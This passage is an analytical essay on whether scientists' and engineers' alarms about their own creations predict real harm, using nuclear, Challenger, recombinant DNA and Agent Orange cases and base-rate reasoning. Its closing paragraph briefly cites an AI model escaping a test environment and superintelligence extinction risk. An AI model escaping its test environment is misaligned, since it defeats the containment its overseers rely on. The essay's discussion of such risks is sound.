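Mikhail Kalashnikov, who designed the AK-47 rifle in the 1940s, said for decades that he slept well and that politicians were to blame for how people used it. Not long before his death in December 2013, he wrote to the head of the Russian Orthodox Church that his spiritual pain was unbearable and asked whether he was guilty of the deaths his rifle had caused. His feelings changed even though the rifle had not become more dangerous, so neither his earlier calm nor his later distress was a good guide to how many people it killed.

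Regret helps a listener judge a danger only if it brings out something new, such as a safety test that the company skipped.

### Why nobody can calculate a hit rate

Sorting the cases by what people expected and what happened gives this table:

| | Harm followed | No such harm followed | Still unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | Nuclear arms race; test fallout (by calculation); Agent Orange; *Challenger* | German atomic bomb; burning atmosphere; recombinant DNA | Nuclear attack on American cities |
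| Calm | Leaded gasoline; NASA managers on the shuttle; Teller on fallout (by calculation) | Bethe on the atmosphere; biologists who saw no risk in recombinant DNA | |

Four of the seven resolved alarms (57%) were correct, but that share is not a reliable estimate of how often builders' alarms are right, because historians and journalists are much more likely to write about a warning that came true. Suppose engineers work on 1,000 projects, 50 of which are dangerous, and raise the alarm about 40 of the dangerous ones and 100 of the safe ones. Then 29% of their alarms are correct. If historians and journalists write about half of the correct alarms but only one in fifty of the false ones, they will cover 20 correct alarms and 2 false ones, and 91% of the alarms on record will be correct.

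These engineers would still be worth listening to if their true hit rate were 29%, because they raised the alarm about 80% of dangerous projects and 11% of safe ones, a likelihood ratio of about 7.6. Calculating that ratio for real engineers requires knowing how often they were calm about safe projects. That box in the table is by far the least complete, because hardly anyone writes the history of a bridge that stood as its builders expected.

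Warnings can also prevent the harm they predict. If half of all correct warnings lead people to remove the danger in time, that half will look like false alarms. But acting on a warning can create a new danger. Fear of a German bomb helped persuade the United States to build one, which started the arms race that Szilard then warned about.

Some warnings can still be checked after people act on them. Sakharov predicted a number of victims per megaton, so von Hippel could assess his estimate even though governments had stopped most of the tests. Biologists could test their warning about recombinant DNA by relaxing the rules and watching for harm. None appeared, so the rules probably had not been preventing a disaster in ordinary experiments. This is weaker evidence about the riskiest experiments, which regulators had more reason to keep restricting.

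The Franck committee's gravest fear was that an enemy might destroy America's major cities in a surprise nuclear attack. Sixty years later, Vaynman (2005) observed that the problems of controlling nuclear material and restraining an arms race "linger unresolved", and they still do. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but that is weak evidence of safety. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% every year, the world would have had a 44% chance of avoiding it for the past 81 years. If it were 0.1%, the chance would have been 92%. The absence of nuclear war therefore favors the lower figure by only about two to one.

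Warnings of extinction are an extreme case of selective memory, because people can only look back on them if extinction hasn't happened. Every past warning will therefore look either false or unresolved.

### What the good warnings had in common

A description of how the harm would happen, in enough detail for other people to check, is a plausible but unreliable sign that a warning is true. Sakharov's paper and the *Challenger* engineers' objections included such descriptions, and both were right. But Teller and Berg also described how harm would happen, and the harms they feared did not occur. Galston's petition was correct in its warning about human health, though it did not mention dioxin.

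A warning is easier to resolve when it makes a claim that others can check. Bethe could answer Teller because Teller had proposed a specific reaction, and biologists could test whether altered bacteria spread. But Manhattan Project scientists, who had a clear idea of how a German bomb would work, could not measure Germany's progress, and their fear lasted until the war in Europe ended.

Evidence of actual damage is somewhat better at separating the alarms that proved right from those that did not. Engineers had seen eroded O-rings, Sakharov could point to leukemia among radiologists, and Galston knew that the herbicides were killing plants on a huge scale. Nobody had seen a patch of air catch fire or an altered bacterium cause an epidemic. But seven alarms are too few to establish a rule, especially one devised after the outcomes were known. The Franck committee is also an exception, because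 it correctly predicted an unprecedented arms race.

In these cases, how responsible the scientists felt doesn't predict whether their warnings were accurate. Szilard, Sakharov and Galston had helped to create what they warned about, or believed they had, and they were right. Berg also felt responsible, enough to give up his own experiment, but the danger proved far smaller than he had feared.

Teller's and Berg's false alarms are still evidence against one step of the debunking argument, that builders would be just as alarmed if the danger were small. Teller co-wrote the report that refuted his own idea, and Berg admitted in print that the skeptics had been right. Both were close to the work, and both stopped worrying when they had good reason to. Histories would be less likely to record scientists who never changed their minds, so these two may not be typical.

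AI developers have given warnings of both kinds. A model's escape from a test environment is like an eroded O-ring, a sign of trouble that has already appeared and can be examined. Human extinction by a superintelligence is more like a burning atmosphere, because people can describe how it might happen but have never seen anything like it. Teller's colleagues could settle his question by comparing how fast the air would gain and lose energy. Nobody has found a comparable calculation for superintelligence, so developers whose alarm is mistaken have no equally clear way to find out.
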